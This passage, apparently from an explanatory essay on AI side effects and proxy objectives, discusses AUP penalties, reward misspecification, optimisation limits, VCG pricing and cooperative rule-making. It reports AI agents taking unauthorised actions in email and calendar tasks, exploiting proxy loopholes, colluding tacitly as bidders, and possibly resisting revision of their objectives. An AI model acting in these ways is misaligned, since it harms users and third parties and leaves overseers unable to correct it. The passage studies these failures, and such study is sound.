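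AUP's results are promising but uneven. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested the agents on the levels they were trained on, and side effects tended to increase with the number of levels. In a separate set of runs on the easiest task, AUP left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%. Raising λ too far again produced an agent that stopped moving.

Current language models still cause side effects of this general kind. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the model took an unauthorised action, such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person. This also happened in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, so checking only for success would miss most of these actions.

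*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied AI agents that could do one another favours, some of which risked harming an absent team. Penalising this harm reduced the share of risky favours that caused it from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of requests granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, so the agents became safer partly by helping less. With automatic reports of errors caused by earlier actions, agents seemed instead to keep granting favours but choose safer ways to do them.

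Relative reachability and AUP share a more basic weakness. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that methods such as AUP preserve the agent's own options. In the hospital where radiologists rely on AI and forget how to read scans, an AI system that could retrain them at any time would have kept its options. It might face little penalty, even if it never retrained anyone and the hospital could not do so.

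Penalties of this kind can restrain an impatient agent, because the additional goals can have a higher discount factor than the task. They do little when agents compete for the same resource. If other boats would take the fish anyway, the sea would end up almost as empty if the agent did nothing, so the agent is barely penalised for its own catch.

### Paying for upkeep

A principal can also reward the agent for the condition of its surroundings. Consider the fishery owner with a 12% discount rate and no fishing costs, who sold the entire stock. Suppose that a government pays this owner b a year for every tonne left in the sea. The best stock now satisfies

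F'(x*) + b = δ,

so the payment works like a cut in the discount rate. At b = 0.08 the owner keeps 300 tonnes, as an owner with a 4% rate would. At 0.12 the owner keeps 500 tonnes and lands the maximum sustainable yield. But the government then pays 60 a year to preserve a catch worth 25, and at 0.22 or more the owner lets the stock fill the sea and never fishes.

Small errors in the payment do little harm here or in the workshop, where people valued each unit of upkeep at 0.5 for its own sake. If the designers there add upkeep to the objective at a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5, total value falls only from 5.625 to 5.525.

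In other environments, rewarding a means even slightly for its own sake can produce the worst possible result, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. An invented conservation programme can illustrate their three-state example. The programme searches for a threatened group of animals, which takes 100 months on average. It then keeps the animals in captivity for a month, for a reward of −1, and releases them into a safe habitat the next month, for a reward of 100. The search then starts again. A full cycle gives a total reward of 99 over about 102 months, or 0.97 a month.

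Captive care leads to releases, so the designers encourage it by giving the agent 2 for each month of care instead of −1. This error of 3 affects only one reward, in a programme where success is worth 100. Releasing the animals as before now earns 102 over 102 months, or 1 a month, but keeping the same animals in captivity for ever earns 2 a month. The agent therefore never releases them, and the true reward is −1 a month, the lowest any policy can earn.

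This is possible because the agent can reach the valuable end only rarely, and can easily remain in a state that leads to that end but has a below-average reward of its own. If each search took one month instead of 100, releasing the animals would score 34 a month, and the small bonus for care would do no harm.

Such errors can arise when a program learns a reward from people's choices. Someone who dislikes the taste of vegetables may still choose them over ice cream for their health. If the program treats every choice as a sign of enjoyment, it will reward eating vegetables, which was only a means to health. Marklund and colleagues cite an agent that learned to play *Montezuma's Revenge* this way. It climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there because it kept receiving the learned reward. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, though they expect the same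 two properties to cause problems more widely.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to reward progress without this risk. Their method gives the agent a bonus for entering a promising state and takes it back when the agent leaves. The conservation agent would get a bonus for finding animals but nothing extra for holding on to them. These bonuses don't change which policy is best. They can help an agent learn to maintain what its objective already requires, but they can't protect something the objective omits or make an impatient owner keep more fish. Rewarding upkeep is safest where people value the surroundings for their own sake, because upkeep is then a goal in itself.

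### Revising the objective

Designers who can't write a complete objective could keep correcting the one they have. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed giving the agent a new proxy at intervals, before the losses from the old one exceed the gains. They also considered requiring the agent to leave everything outside its proxy unchanged.

Combining the two ideas would work well for the recommendation system, in which revenue and engagement quality start at 1 and diversity and well-being start at 7. The designers first let the system trade revenue against diversity, which brings both to 5 while the other two quantities stay fixed. They then do the same with quality and well-being. True utility rises from 16 to 20, the highest feasible level, although the proxy never covers more than two of the four quantities.

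Neth objects that, under this remedy, the designers would have to measure well-being to hold it fixed or to know when it needs attention, and they could not measure it before.

The objection is hard to answer if the agent has to hold well-being exactly constant. It is weaker if the designers only need to notice that something has gone wrong, since people often recognise a loss they failed to foresee. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could keep learning from its designers' reactions, ask them about uncertain outcomes, and look for evidence of their wishes in the environment. They leave open when this would be enough to avert a catastrophe.

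Revising the objective worked in practice for Google's advertising formula. The company had time to correct the formula because the damage from poor ads was reversible. Revision can also make an objective worse, as when Canada's fisheries minister set aside the cautious rule for cod in 1989.

Revising an agent's objective cannot bring back an extinct species, and an agent that judges changes by its present goal may resist being given a new one. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli designed AUP partly for this reason. They treat specifying a reward as a repeated game, in which the agent should avoid closing off options until its designers have had a chance to correct their mistakes.

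### Optimising less

If pursuing a proxy helps at first and does harm later, the designers can stop the agent before the harm begins. Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for when to stop, which requires the designers to know the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward. A step is sure to raise the true reward if that angle and the angle between the step and the proxy add up to less than 90°.

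When the cleaning robot's proxy counts only visits to the hall, it is at 45° to the true reward. Under the battery limit 2x + y ≤ 6, the robot reaches the limit with a true reward of 4, and its next step would be at 63° to the proxy. The two angles add up to 108°, so the robot stops, which prevents its true reward from falling to 3. Under the limit x + 2y ≤ 6, the next step is at only 27° to the proxy. The total is 72°, so the robot continues and earns 6.

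When the designers know less, the guarantee makes the robot give up reward it could safely have earned. If they know only that the proxy is within 70° of the true reward, the total in the second case is 97°, so the robot must stop at 4 and lose a third of that reward.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues prove a related result they call Goldilocks' Law. Their agent starts with a mix of harmless policies. It multiplies the probability of each by e^(λg), where g is the policy's expected proxy reward and λ is the optimisation pressure, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If some policies in the mix may turn out better than others, some proxy and some level of pressure will improve on the starting mix, however little information the proxy contains.

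In an invented example, an agent starts with 1,000 equally likely plans. Of these, 500 have a true value of 0.6 and a proxy score of 1, and 499 have a true value of 0.4 and a proxy score of 0. The last plan exploits a loophole, so its true value is 0 but its proxy score is 2.

| Optimisation pressure (λ) | Chance of choosing the loophole | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 2.2% | 0.57 |
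| 5 | 23% | 0.46 |
| 10 | 98% | 0.01 |

The theorem shows that some level of pressure helps, but it gives no method for finding that level, and the improvement may be tiny. A better average can also come with greater danger. At λ = 2.5, the agent does better on average than at the start, but it is 22 times as likely to choose the loophole.

AI developers already limit optimisation by stopping training early or by keeping a language model close to the version they started from. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that this also limits how useful a system can be, since much of the hope for advanced AI is that it will find solutions people have not thought of. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli warn that if a safety penalty lowers performance, developers may cut corners to get ahead of their rivals.

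Another way to optimise less is to choose an objective with diminishing returns, or one for which more is not always better. Diminishing returns correct for slightly wrong weights but not for omissions. Suppose an agent divides ten hectares between crops, x, and wildflowers, y, and its proxy slightly undervalues the flowers. If the agent maximises x + 0.9y, it plants only crops. If it maximises √x + 0.9√y, it plants about 5.5 hectares of crops and 4.5 of flowers. But if the proxy leaves the flowers out, an agent that maximises √x still gives all ten hectares to crops.

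A set point is a target that is as bad to exceed as to fall short of, and it can protect things the proxy omits. An agent told to plant exactly five hectares of crops has no reason to plant a sixth. But the target has to be for the right quantity. In the fishery, a target for the size of the stock is safer than a fixed yearly catch. Agents may also fail to follow a set point, as the language models in BioBlue did when they began increasing a quantity without limit.

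### Pricing shared damage

When several agents damage the same environment, restraint by one of them may achieve little. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, propose charging each agent for the harm it does to the others. They use the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a standard method from economics. Each agent reports how much it values each option, and the option with the highest total wins. Agent i then pays

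(the best total the others could have had without i) − (the total the others get from the winning option).

In a single decision, an agent can't gain by lying, because its report affects which option wins but not what it pays for that option. For example, if a fleet values trawling a bay at 10, while a village and a hotel value leaving it alone at 6 and 3, trawling wins by 10 to 9 and the fleet pays 9. If the village and the hotel had valued the bay at 8 and 4, they would have won by 12 to 10. But the village would have paid 6 and the hotel 2, because neither could have outbid the fleet alone. The method charges any agent whose report changes the decision, so it gives nobody a prior right to an unspoiled bay.

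Ng and colleagues argue that such charges could restrain a paperclip maximiser. As its output grew, extra paperclips would be worth less to it, and stopping it would be worth more to everyone else. They acknowledge that this fails if one superintelligent agent's interests outweigh everyone else's. Someone would also have to enforce the result, and future generations would count only if somebody bid on their behalf.

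They also simulated a market for pollution permits. Two oil refineries each earn $0.20 a litre before paying for pollution, and one emits twice as much as the other for the same output. With no charge for pollution, they together emit 302,664 tons of greenhouse gases a day. A charge of $190 a ton reduces this to 28,682. In the permit market, an authority instead auctions 15,000 one-ton permits a day.

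When each refinery bid what the next batch of permits was worth to it, the refineries paid about $11 million in total, or roughly $740 a permit. Ng and colleagues then let learning agents place the bids. Agents that each maximised their own profit lowered the price to about $100. Agents rewarded for their joint profit learned to get the permits for nothing, although they never communicated. When each agent gained from the other's losses, the price stayed at around $550.

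Collusion let bidders avoid paying for pollution, but the authority still issued only 15,000 permits, so pollution remained limited. A cap is therefore safer for the environment than a price that depends on bidding, but the authority has to set the cap correctly, which Canada failed to do for cod.

### Talking and making rules

Users can also agree on limits themselves. In 1992 Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner reported laboratory experiments in which groups of eight people drew on a shared resource for money. Without discussion, groups with plenty to invest earned about 21% of the greatest possible net return. One discussion raised this to 55%, and repeated discussions to 73%.

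Fines without discussion worked poorly. Groups using them earned 37% before paying for the fines and only 9% afterwards. Groups that talked once and then chose their own system of fines earned 93%, or 90% after costs. Groups that talked but decided against fines earned only 56%, though some of this difference may be due to the kind of group that agrees to fines rather than the fines themselves.

A 2010 study by Marco Janssen and colleagues found a similar pattern when people harvested a simulated resource that regrew on screen. Communication improved the harvest, but punishment alone did not. The groups were small enough for all members to communicate with each other, which is much harder for the crews of thousands of fishing boats.

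Discussion can also help AI agents. In GovSim, four agents persuaded a greedier fifth agent to fish less. Other groups emptied the lake before they could talk, and an enforced limit on the first month's catch would have given them the chance to do so.
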